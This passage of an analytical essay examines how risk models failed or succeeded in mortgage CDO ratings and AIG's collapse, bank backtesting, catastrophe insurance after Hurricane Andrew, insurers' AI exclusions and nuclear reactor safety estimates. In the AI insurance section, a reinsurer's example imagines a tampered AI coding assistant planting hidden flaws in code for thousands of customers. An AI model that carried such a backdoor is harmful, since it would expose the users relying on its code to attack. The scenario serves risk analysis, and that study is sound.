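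The error arose from how the agencies divided the work. One group rated mortgage securities, and another rated CDOs, taking the first group's ratings as inputs and treating the securities much like company bonds. A company bond carries a lot of risk specific to that company, which pooling reduces. Mortgage securities already had that benefit because each drew on loans from many places, so the second group gave credit for diversification that the first had already counted. For CDOs made from corporate CDOs, a single group did all the work and traced the risk down to the individual companies, and that market stayed much smaller.

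The rating agencies' conduct was a problem as well as their models. According to the finance researchers Griffin and Tang, 91.2% of the AAA CDO notes issued before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA, one grade lower. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA layers would have had an average rating of BBB and been worth about 20% less. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could go to a competitor, which gave the agencies a commercial reason to be generous. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), the published version of Benmelech's study, finds that layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which is consistent with banks shopping for the best grade. But more than 80% of the layers had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping cannot explain most of the failure.

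### Predicted and realised defaults

The best record of outcomes for mortgage CDOs is the count of "events of default". These usually occur when the assets in the pool, after adjustment for downgrades, are worth less than the face value of the layers originally rated AAA. MacKenzie reports the share of CDOs that had an event of default, grouped by when they were issued.

| Issued | Share with an event of default |
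|---|---|
| 2005 | About 30% |
| First half of 2006 | Over 40% |
| Second half of 2006 | Over 70% |

An event of default does not mean that every AAA investor has lost money, so these figures are not directly comparable with Fitch's predicted rate of 0.19%. But the different definitions cannot plausibly explain such a large gap, especially since Fitch's prediction covered ten years and the pools reached an event of default in five or six at most.

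The AAA layers of the original mortgage securities did much better. When MacKenzie wrote, the agencies had downgraded many of them but only a few had defaulted, even though American mortgages had by then defaulted at close to the rate in the agencies' AAA stress scenario. The older models, which worked from the loans themselves, therefore came fairly close to working as intended. The large error arose when a second set of models used the resulting ratings as inputs.

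### AIG and the price of a promise

The insurance group AIG took on the same risk by selling credit-default swaps through its Financial Products unit. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a particular bond fails. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put the face value of AIG's swaps at $527 billion at the end of 2007. Nearly all the trouble came from the $78 billion of swaps on mortgage and other mixed CDOs.

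Forster (2010), an executive of the unit, told the official inquiry that its credit memos usually listed every bond inside a CDO, with its rating and expected life, and gave the losses that the junior layers would absorb before AIG had to pay. The memos also reported the risk according to the "Gorton Model", named after Gary Gorton, an economist who advised the unit. This was an analysis of whether the bonds would eventually pay, and it indicated a negligible chance that AIG would lose money. Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit, called the insured securities "money good".

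The contracts exposed AIG to another risk, which the model did not cover. Although AIG valued the risk with a model, many of the contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral if the insured securities fell in market value, even if no one had missed a payment. Goldman Sachs could demand collateral after a fall of more than 4%, as long as AIG kept its AA rating, and Société Générale after a fall of more than 8%. If AIG lost its rating, the thresholds shrank or disappeared.

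The unit had decided by the end of 2005 to stop taking on more of this risk, but its exposure kept growing for a while because it completed deals already under way. The managers of some CDOs could also replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007. The credit memo, which described the pool on the day AIG signed, might therefore not match the pool AIG was insuring two years later.

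On 26 July 2007, Goldman Sachs emailed an executive at the unit to warn him that a demand for collateral was coming (Nagel, 2015). The two firms could not agree on the amount because the securities hardly traded. Goldman valued one CDO at 85% of its face value while Merrill Lynch valued it at 99%, but Merrill's figure was not an offer to buy.

Two weeks later, on 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer find fair prices for some of their American mortgage securities. The funds were small, but investors had treated model values as estimates of the price they would get if they sold, and a large bank had now announced that some of these securities had no price to estimate. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another, and the European Central Bank supplied about €95 billion that day. The same day, AIG gave its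 first public account of its swaps on mixed CDOs in a call with investors. Cassano said he could hardly imagine a realistic case in which the unit would lose a dollar on them.

By mid-2008, AIG was paying out billions. McDonald and Paulson give the totals for its swaps on these CDOs, in billions of dollars.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
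| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

On 15 September all three agencies downgraded AIG, and the demands rose by $8.6 billion from the previous business day. AIG's weakness had prompted the downgrades, which then weakened it further. The government rescued the company the next day, with help that eventually reached as much as $182.3 billion.

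McDonald and Paulson found that almost none of the insured CDOs' principal had been written off at that point. AIG had paid over $22 billion because others had changed their estimates of future losses. Goldman Sachs alone had received $8.4 billion on swaps covering about $13.9 billion of securities by the time the government settled those contracts. The $8.4 billion matched AIG's own calculation of how far the securities had fallen in value.

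Besides selling the swaps, AIG had lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies, taken cash in return, and invested much of the cash in mortgage securities. The borrowers could soon ask for their money back, and on 15 September 2008 AIG had to return $5.2 billion. It lost about $21 billion on this business that year, which a better model of the swaps would not have prevented. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital.

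### Were the crisis prices right?

AIG's executives later argued that the securities were sound and that the market had panicked. This argument is worth taking seriously because a price in a panic may reflect the seller's need for cash more than the asset's value. MacKenzie's earlier essay *End of the World Trade* describes how this happens. Once people stop believing one another's valuations, most deals cease, and a growing share of the remaining sellers are forced to sell.

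In late 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the CDOs that AIG had insured. The company paid 47% of their face value and could wait to sell them. By the time it had sold them, mostly in 2012, it had earned a total return of 35%. McDonald and Paulson compared each security with an index of similar ones. The median security gained 35% and beat the index by 14 percentage points, so the recovery went beyond a general rise in mortgage prices.

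By October 2014, 12% of the original value of these securities had been written off, and a little over a third was still outstanding. Ignoring interest, losses alone would justify the 2008 price only if roughly 90% of the remaining amount also went unpaid, which seems unlikely. Buyers in 2008 were right to want some discount for the long wait and uncertainty, but a good part of the gap was probably a fire-sale discount.

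The same figures show that the securities were not "money good", since 59% of them had suffered write-offs. The model's estimate of almost no losses was closer to the eventual 12% than the market's 53% was. But a near-zero chance of loss is a much stronger claim than a price, and it was wrong for most of the securities it covered.

Even a perfect forecast of the write-offs would not have saved AIG. By 2014, write-offs came to about $10 billion on a set of securities slightly larger in total than AIG's swaps. AIG could have paid that amount, since it had about $96 billion of equity at the end of 2007, but it could not produce the collateral in September 2008. A useful risk estimate for AIG had to cover the price that other firms would put on the securities during a panic, because the collateral it owed under its contracts depended on that price.

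### Why belief changed so suddenly

Investors had bad news about subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) well before August 2007. The official American inquiry, the FCIC, dates the first fall in an index of BBB-rated layers of mortgage securities to November 2006. The index fell again in December after two lenders closed, and the risk officers of the big investment banks expected more closures. A theory of the crisis has to explain why the top layers stayed near full price for months after that and then lost their buyers within weeks.

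Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 2012 that people ignore some unlikely outcomes entirely. In their model, banks meet the demand for safe assets by creating securities that are safe unless a neglected outcome occurs. Banks create too many of these securities because the prices don't include the neglected risk. When news makes investors aware of the outcome, they discover that they hold much more risk than they wanted and try to sell at the same time.

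A telephone call from March 2007, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, fits this account very well. An investment firm uncovered the neglected outcome by asking Fitch about its mortgage ratings. Fitch said the ratings were driven by borrowers' credit scores and by house prices rising a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. When the firm asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, Fitch replied that its model would start to break down. If prices fell by 1% or 2% a year, Fitch said, the model would break down completely and losses might reach the AA or AAA layers.

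Some insiders did see the risk, however. In December 2006 a manager at one rating agency hoped in an email that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". That looks more like a problem of incentives than a failure to notice the risk.

Gorton himself, with Tri Vi Dang and Bengt Holmström, offers a different explanation. Senior debt is easy to trade because it is so well protected that examining it isn't worthwhile, so neither buyer nor seller has to worry that the other knows more. Bad news can make losses likely enough that examining the debt becomes worthwhile. Buyers who can't examine it then fear that the seller has, and they stop buying. On this view, a modest fall in expected value can close a market because buyers lack information, even though the same lack of information makes trading easier in normal times.

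This explains the timing better. The BBB layers, where losses were always possible, had been falling in price since 2006, while investors abruptly stopped buying the top layers. It also fits how investors worked. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers could buy only securities above a minimum rating, so many of them had little need to examine the securities beyond their ratings. AIG's shareholders also had little information about the dangerous CDOs, which the company called "multisector". McDonald and Paulson found that the word does not appear in AIG's annual report for 2006 and appears 23 times in the one for 2007.

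Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that risk models can themselves add to the danger in a market. A risk model affects the market when many firms act on it, whereas a weather forecaster's model does not affect the weather. If firms measure risk in the same way, they all see it rise on the same day, sell the same assets and push prices down further. The model is built on data from times when its users were not all selling, so it omits the danger they create by selling together.

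McDonald and Paulson's figures suggest that if AIG had failed, six banks would have lost about $10 billion in collateral that it owed them. The banks would then have had to sell about $312 billion of assets to restore their earlier ratio of equity to assets. Each bank would have lost less than a tenth of its equity, so modeling each one separately would have shown that it could bear the loss.

MacKenzie's history describes a slower version of the same process. Before mortgage CDOs became common, buyers of the lower layers of mortgage securities were careful because they would take the early losses. The shared assumption of 0.3 made repackaging those layers so profitable that CDOs displaced the careful buyers. With fewer people checking, lenders could make worse loans. The ratings had helped to change the mortgages they were supposed to measure, and the default data from the 1990s came from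 loans made under closer scrutiny.

The three accounts are compatible, and each seems strongest on a different part of the story. Neglect and a shared model explain how the exposure grew so large. Debt that nobody had reason to examine explains why the market stopped in August 2007 when the bad news was nine months old. (Prices can also jump because those who bear a risk have lost capital, as happened in catastrophe insurance after Hurricane Andrew.)

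These explanations differ more on what would have helped. If the problem was neglect, someone needed to test the missing scenario, which would have taken little effort. If investors had no reason to look, they would have ignored a better analysis, and regulators would have had to require one and publish it. If Danielsson is right, even a good model becomes less accurate as more firms adopt it, so supervisors need to know how many firms rely on it. This last concern also applies to AI developers that use similar tests and monitors.

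### Counting bad days

Banks did have a routine way to compare their models with outcomes. Value at risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Regulators backtest the model by counting breaches, the days when the loss exceeded value at risk, over 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 breaches on average.

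The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorted the results into three zones in 1996. Up to four breaches put a bank in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where regulators ask questions and usually require more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where regulators presume the model is faulty.

If the model is right and the days are independent, a bank has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches and only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more. The test is therefore fair to good models, but it is much weaker at catching moderately bad ones. A bank whose true breach rate is 2%, twice what it claims, still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone.

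In the second half of 2007, several large banks, including UBS of Switzerland, recorded far more breaches than their models predicted. The test showed that the models were wrong, but only when the banks were already losing money. It had produced few warnings during the preceding year of calm markets.

A breach also counts the same whether the bank lost slightly more than the limit or 50 times as much. If a bank uses a model to value securities that seldom trade, the daily gains and losses in the backtest come from that model as well, so the backtest can show no breaches until somebody changes a wrong valuation. The shared graders in OpenAI's forecasts could hide errors in a similar way.

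Banks have too little data to check their estimates of rarer losses. If a bank estimates that a daily loss of a certain size should occur once in ten years, or 2,500 trading days, it would need 25 years of data to expect 2.5 breaches. If such losses really occurred every two years, five times as often as estimated, the bank would still have about a 61% chance of seeing none in a given year. Estimates of yearly losses are even harder to check. For a limit that should be exceeded in one year out of 1,000, the bank would have to wait 2,500 years to expect 2.5 breaches, and neither the bank nor its model would stay the same for that long. The test can show that a model has a good record on ordinary bad days, but that is weak evidence about how it will perform in a year when house prices fall everywhere.

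### Loans without a market price

Officials have recently raised similar concerns about private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies. These loans rarely trade, so the funds usually value them with models. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, published a review of how firms value private assets. It found much good practice, but also conflicts of interest that firms had not fully identified or documented. Many firms lacked set criteria for deciding when an important event should prompt them to revalue an asset before the next scheduled date. Without such criteria, a fund can keep reporting an old value after the borrower's position has worsened, and investors who leave at that value gain at the expense of those who stay.

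In October 2025, after the American car-parts maker First Brands and subprime car lender Tricolor had collapsed, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey told a parliamentary committee that he was again seeing loans sliced into layers. He said this set off alarm bells for people who remembered the years before 2008, but he left open whether the two failures were isolated. That December the Bank began an exercise to find out how private funds, banks and other investors would react together to a severe downturn. A fund's model can be reasonable for its own loans and still omit what happens when other funds need cash in the same week.

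## Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe insurance

Before 1992, insurers relied on past claims, which hid a hurricane risk that a small modelling firm had already calculated. In the mortgage crisis, by contrast, models hid the risk until losses revealed it. Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about twice what they had thought any hurricane could.

### Calm decades on a crowded coast

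Insurers once marked the properties they covered with pins on a map, to avoid having too many in the path of one disaster. Churney and Ma (2012), of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, write that this slow practice had largely died out by the 1960s and 1970s, and that many companies estimated their possible losses from their own limited claims data. Few severe hurricanes came ashore in those decades, but the population density of the south-eastern Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990.

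Old claims therefore understated what the same storm would cost years later. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) uses loss records that were corrected for where people had moved. The correction implies that the damage from a storm of a given size grew by about 5% a year, after inflation. At that rate, a 1970 claim would understate the cost of the same storm in 1990 by a factor of about 2.7.

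Most insurers also didn't track the value of the property they covered. Karen Clark, who founded AIR, says in The Insurer's *Karen Clark* that insurers estimated their possible losses from the premiums they collected. This was circular, because an insurer that halved its rate after a calm period on the coast would also halve its estimated hurricane loss, even though it still covered the same houses.

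Hurricane Hugo hit the Carolinas in 1989 and cost insurers about $4 billion. No earlier disaster had cost them $1 billion. *Federal Reinsurance for Disasters* (Torregrosa, 2002), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that insurers then reassessed the risk and decided that no future hurricane would cost more than $8 billion. Insurance & Technology gives the supposed maximum as $7 billion and explains that insurers thought Charleston, the city Hugo had hit, was large enough to be a guide to other places. But *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) points out that the Miami area had nearly four times Charleston's population and that Andrew's maximum winds were almost the same as Hugo's. Without a model, insurers could have multiplied Hugo's cost by four to get $16 billion, which is very close to what Andrew cost, though the match is partly luck.

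### How a catastrophe model works

AIR, founded in 1987, calculated losses from simulated storms instead of past claims. Its modellers build a catalogue of imaginary hurricanes, giving each a track, a strength and a yearly frequency that fit what meteorologists know about real ones. For each storm, the model calculates the wind at every insured property and uses engineering data to estimate the share of the building's value that the wind would destroy. It multiplies that share by the building's value, applies the terms of the policy and adds up the results.

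Let storm i occur λ_i times a year on average and cost L_i. The expected yearly loss is the sum of λ_i·L_i over the whole catalogue. The chance that at least one storm in a year costs more than x is

1 − exp(−Λ(x)),

where Λ(x) is the sum of λ_i over the storms that cost more than x. Suppose the catalogue has 200 storms that would each cost more than $15 billion, and each occurs once in 10,000 years. Then Λ is 0.02, so such a loss has about a 2% chance of happening in any year. There would still be a 67% chance of 20 years without one, so an insurer looking only at two decades of claims would probably see nothing.

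Modellers can also learn from storms that struck before a coast was heavily developed. Clark noted that a Category 4 hurricane had hit Long Island and New England in 1938, and estimated that a severe hurricane there in 1992 could cost well over $20 billion. Churney and Ma say that AIR's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion.

### What Andrew cost

Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma recall that most of the industry was sceptical, and Insurance & Technology reports that it took about nine months for the figure to be accepted. The final count was $15.5 billion. Torregrosa puts the losses at $17 billion in 1999 dollars and says that 11 small insurers filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) counts 12 failures, which left $400 million of claims unpaid,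 and says that State Farm's home insurance arm survived only because its parent company put in emergency capital.

Insurers had some reason to doubt AIR. The firm was five years old and had never faced a test this large. It had only about 30 clients, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). It also sold the models it was asking insurers to trust. An insurer that believed the models would have had to charge more than its competitors or cover fewer coastal houses, which probably made the models easier to dismiss.

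Andrew confirmed only part of AIR's model. AIR already knew where the storm had landed when it made its $13 billion estimate, so the estimate tested the model's calculation of damage and insured values but not its assumptions about how often such storms occur. Torregrosa reports that meteorologists couldn't say whether a loss like Andrew's should be expected every 50 years, every 100 years or less often. Clark insisted that Andrew was not a rare event. One storm could show that insurers were wrong about their maximum loss, but it couldn't establish how often such losses occur.

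### Revised odds or lost capital?

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to cover their largest losses. In a typical contract, a reinsurer might pay up to $100 million of an insurer's losses from one disaster after the insurer has covered the first $200 million. Torregrosa reports that reinsurance prices nearly doubled after Andrew. Insurers also got less coverage. National Underwriter's *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) reports that the average American catastrophe reinsurance programme covered about $144 million before Andrew and $94 million by January 1993.

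Froot and O'Connell offer two explanations for this repricing. One, which they call probability updating, is that the hurricane led people to raise their estimates of the risk. People may have neglected an unlikely outcome until it happened, as some economists think mortgage investors did. The other explanation is that reinsurers had paid out much of their capital and could not quickly raise more, which left them less to back new contracts. A reinsurer in that position would charge more even if its estimate of the risk had not changed.

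Either explanation can account for higher prices and smaller purchases. To distinguish between them, Froot and O'Connell looked at contracts whose risks reinsurers should learn little about from a hurricane, such as those that mainly covered earthquakes. If reinsurers had only revised their estimates of hurricane risk, the prices of these contracts should barely have changed. But the same capital backs all of a reinsurer's contracts, so a capital shortage should raise all their prices.

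They used 489 contracts from 1970 to 1994 and measured price as the premium divided by the expected payout, which they calculated from a fixed set of probabilities. In simplified form, their equation is

change in price = β·(recent losses) + γ·(recent losses × the contract's exposure to that kind of loss).

A shortage of capital makes β positive, and revised odds make γ positive. Froot and O'Connell found that a $10 billion disaster raised the price of an average contract by 19–40% over the following year, regardless of what the contract covered, and cut the amount of reinsurance bought by 5–16%. Exposure had much less effect on price. When they sorted contracts by region, they found that an insurer with all of its business in the affected region paid only about 4% more than one with none. When they sorted by type of disaster, the more exposed contracts showed no extra increase. In the year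 after Andrew, prices rose most for the insurers least exposed to hurricanes.

In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Jeremy Stein warned that Froot and O'Connell had to estimate each contract's exposure, and that errors in those estimates would make γ look too small and β too large. He doubted that such errors could explain such strong results. Another problem is that Andrew discredited a way of estimating losses that insurers also used for other disasters, so a reinsurer might reasonably have raised its estimate of earthquake losses. In the test, the effect of that change would look like a shortage of capital. This objection is weaker for the many ordinary disasters in the data, which did not discredit anyone's method of estimating losses.

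Torregrosa's figures complicate the capital explanation, because the total capital of American property insurers grew by more than $4 billion in 1992. But companies differed widely, and the total doesn't show how much capital was available for catastrophe reinsurance. The later fall in prices, of about 30%, is better evidence for the capital explanation. It came mostly between 1995 and 1998, as investors brought in new money. Over the same years the industry became more worried about large disasters, and Froot (1999), in *Introduction to "The Financing of Catastrophe Risk"*, writes that it regularly discussed losses of $50–100 billion. If prices had mainly followed beliefs about the odds of a large disaster, they should have stayed high.

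A sudden rise in the price of insuring a risk is therefore an unreliable measure of how much anyone has revised its probability. Part of the rise can reflect how little money is left to cover losses, and after Andrew most of it probably did.

### False precision

Insurers and regulators adopted catastrophe models widely after 1992. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) argues that the industry relies too comfortably on one output of these models, the probable maximum loss, and that this often gives "a false sense of security", as the old methods had in 1992. The name is misleading because the figure is usually a modeled once-in-100-year or once-in-250-year loss, and a worse storm can cost far more. The article draws on material from Karen Clark & Company, Clark's later firm, which sells a rival method.

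The complaint has merit whoever makes it. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) compares estimates for a repeat of Andrew on the same track. Two leading modelling firms, RMS and Verisk, estimate an insured loss of about $100 billion, while Clark's firm estimates $70 billion. If the storm passed 50 miles further north and hit Miami directly, the loss would exceed $200 billion.

Estimates of frequency can differ much more. Froot and O'Connell fitted two standard curves to the losses from 26 hurricanes in the south-eastern United States between 1949 and 1994. The first curve implies that about 0.7% of such hurricanes cost more than $15 billion, and the second implies almost 10%. At 26 hurricanes in 46 years, a loss that large would occur about once in 250 years under the first curve and about once in 18 years under the second. They preferred the first curve because it fitted the losses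 better, but 26 storms are too few to rule out the second with much confidence. A catastrophe model adds knowledge of weather and buildings, which should narrow the range, but the number of severe storms on record stays the same.

### AI risk in ordinary policies

Insurers have even less experience of losses from AI. Much of their exposure is "silent", meaning that ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports an estimate from the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Like the insurers of 1992, today's insurers may be collecting premiums for a risk they haven't measured.

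In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. It also describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can file an exclusion without using it. For example, aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

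Some insurers sell AI cover, but in small amounts compared with what the largest developers could owe. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers that much.

Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest in it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, estimated in a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, makes money by finding cover for clients, and it opposes broad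 exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes its chief executive as saying they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Insurers benefit if they can exclude a difficult risk without lowering the premium.

Lost capital cannot explain the AI exclusions. Marsh's chief executive said that there had been very few AI claims so far, as Saini reports in *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*. An Aon executive, whom aicentral quotes from the Financial Times, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but feared a failure in a widely used model that would set off thousands of claims at once. An AI exclusion is therefore poor evidence that an insurer has calculated a high risk, since the insurer may have no calculation it trusts.

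### A ceiling instead of a probability

In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re published an example of how to insure a risk without knowing its probability. In the example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies. Each pays up to $2 million and costs an average of $15,000 a year, so premiums total $150 million. Ordinary incidents hit about 2% of customers each year and cost $250,000 each, for a total of $50 million. The insurer can estimate these ordinary losses from its own records.

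Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and that somebody has tampered with the underlying model so that it puts a hidden flaw in the code it recommends. If attackers use the flaw against all 4,000 at once, the insurer could owe up to 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion, which is the maximum loss rather than the expected loss. Nothing like this has happened, so Gen Re argues that no one can estimate the probability of such an attack.

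Gen Re's solution is to write a limit into each policy on losses from a shared software source. If that limit is $100,000, the insurer's maximum payout falls to $400 million, or $1 billion if all 10,000 customers turn out to depend on the same source. The table also estimates how often the event could happen before payouts used up the $100 million a year left after ordinary claims, ignoring the insurer's other costs.

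| Terms for a shared flaw | Most that one event can cost | Multiple of yearly premiums | Insurer breaks even if it happens once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million each, 4,000 customers | $8 billion | 53 | 80 years |
| $100,000 each, 10,000 customers | $1 billion | 6.7 | 10 years |
| $100,000 each, 4,000 customers | $400 million | 2.7 | 4 years |

With the full limit, the insurer needs to know whether the event is rarer than once in 80 years, which it couldn't learn from any test or claims record. With the lower limit, it can badly misjudge the probability and still make money on average. But it may not survive one bad year, so it still needs capital or reinsurance. Reinsurers often limit their share too, generally to about three times the premium they receive.

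Other researchers would instead estimate the missing probability. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using the pattern of losses from a similar process until data on AI are available. For example, losses from ordinary warehouse robots could stand in for losses from AI-driven ones. One version adds a small chance of an extreme loss. This could work well for common failures, but for the worst ones it has the same weakness as Ord and colleagues' formula, because experts have to choose the numbers that matter most. Insurers who judged Miami's risk by Charleston also relied on a similar case, and it left out most of the factors that mattered.

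A ceiling depends on the insurer knowing which customers share a supplier, much as insurers in 1992 needed to know what they covered on the coast. The $400 million figure covers only the suppliers the insurer has identified. A court might also interpret the wording differently. The main weakness is that the lower limit reduces the insurer's payout but not the damage. In Gen Re's example, customers lose up to $7.6 billion of coverage and have to absorb those losses themselves, which they are probably less able to do than the insurer. As a reinsurer, Gen Re benefits from such limits because they reduce its own exposure.

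AI developers can also limit exposure, for example by restricting how many agents run at once or which systems those agents can reach. This is useful when nobody can estimate the chance of failure. But these limits bound harm much more loosely than a policy limit bounds an insurer's loss, because a developer can't set a maximum on the harm by contract.

Some industry officials want the American government to cover AI liabilities above what private insurers can pay. Congress considered similar proposals for natural disasters after Andrew. Torregrosa warned that a public programme could expose taxpayers to large losses and that subsidised cover could lead people to take fewer precautions. If the government charged for AI cover, it would also need an estimate of the probability of losses, which private insurers say they don't have.

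## Nuclear reactors: calculated and observed core damage

In the early 1970s, American reactor engineers had no meltdowns to check their calculations against, whereas hurricane modellers could compare simulated storms with real ones. Commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled type had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. A rate just below that limit would still mean more than one meltdown a year among 100 reactors.

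The Atomic Energy Commission therefore began a calculation in 1972, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took about 60 people and $4 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Stephen Hanauer wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

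### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core can melt if the cooling stops. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether each safety system that should respond works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. Its frequency is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each later step.

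Fault trees supply those probabilities. An analyst starts with the failure of a whole system, such as emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of broken pumps, closed valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst can then estimate how often a system will fail even if it never has, because its parts have failed elsewhere. Reactors had not been running long enough to provide most of the failure rates, so Rasmussen's team relied heavily on data from other industries, including chemical plants and fossil-fuel power stations.

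Suppose, for illustration, a pipe bursts once in 100 reactor-years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in a million reactor-years. But if one crew maintains both pumps and leaves both disabled one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the core melts about eleven times as often.

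Engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure. Like the correlation between mortgages, it can matter more than the failure rates of the separate parts. Rasmussen's team knew that earlier studies had predicted far fewer system failures than happened, and looked for shared causes at every stage. They still called this search the most uncertain part of the study.

Adding up the paths gave a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the team expected to be operating by about 1980. The team had analysed only two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. They advised against applying the results to more than 100 reactors or for more than about five years, because they expected reactors to become safer, which would make the estimate too high.

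### The Lewis panel

The team put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Many of the component failure rates were uncertain by a factor of three or ten either way. If two rates are each uncertain by a factor of three and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. If the same misjudgement affects both rates, that factor rises to nine.

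The executive summary gave readers a simpler message, that an accident among 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed a lack of data, some questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had calculated.

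Other errors pushed the estimate up. The study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The panel thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

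Nuclear industry analysts disagreed with parts of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's mean estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But it also says the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the panel's main complaint. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, reports a milder industry view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

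In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the panel's findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method. The NRC had lost confidence in a model-based estimate without waiting for an accident, but it had no better figure to replace it. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and suffered severe core damage.

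### Three accidents or five cores?

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events worldwide in about 10,000–15,000 reactor-years. The lower figure is the number of accidents, which were Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The higher figure is the number of damaged cores, since Fukushima damaged three.

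Suppose the total by 2011 was about 14,500 reactor-years, near the top of that range. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents is 14,500/20,000, or about 0.7. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.725)·(1 + 0.725 + 0.725²/2) ≈ 4%.

With only 10,000 reactor-years, the chance is 1.4%. The table also includes results for 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's uncertainty range.

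| Outcome by 2011 | Chance at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more accidents | 4% | 70% |
| Two or more accidents (Chernobyl left out) | 16% | 88% |
| Five or more damaged cores, if independent | 0.1% | 30% |

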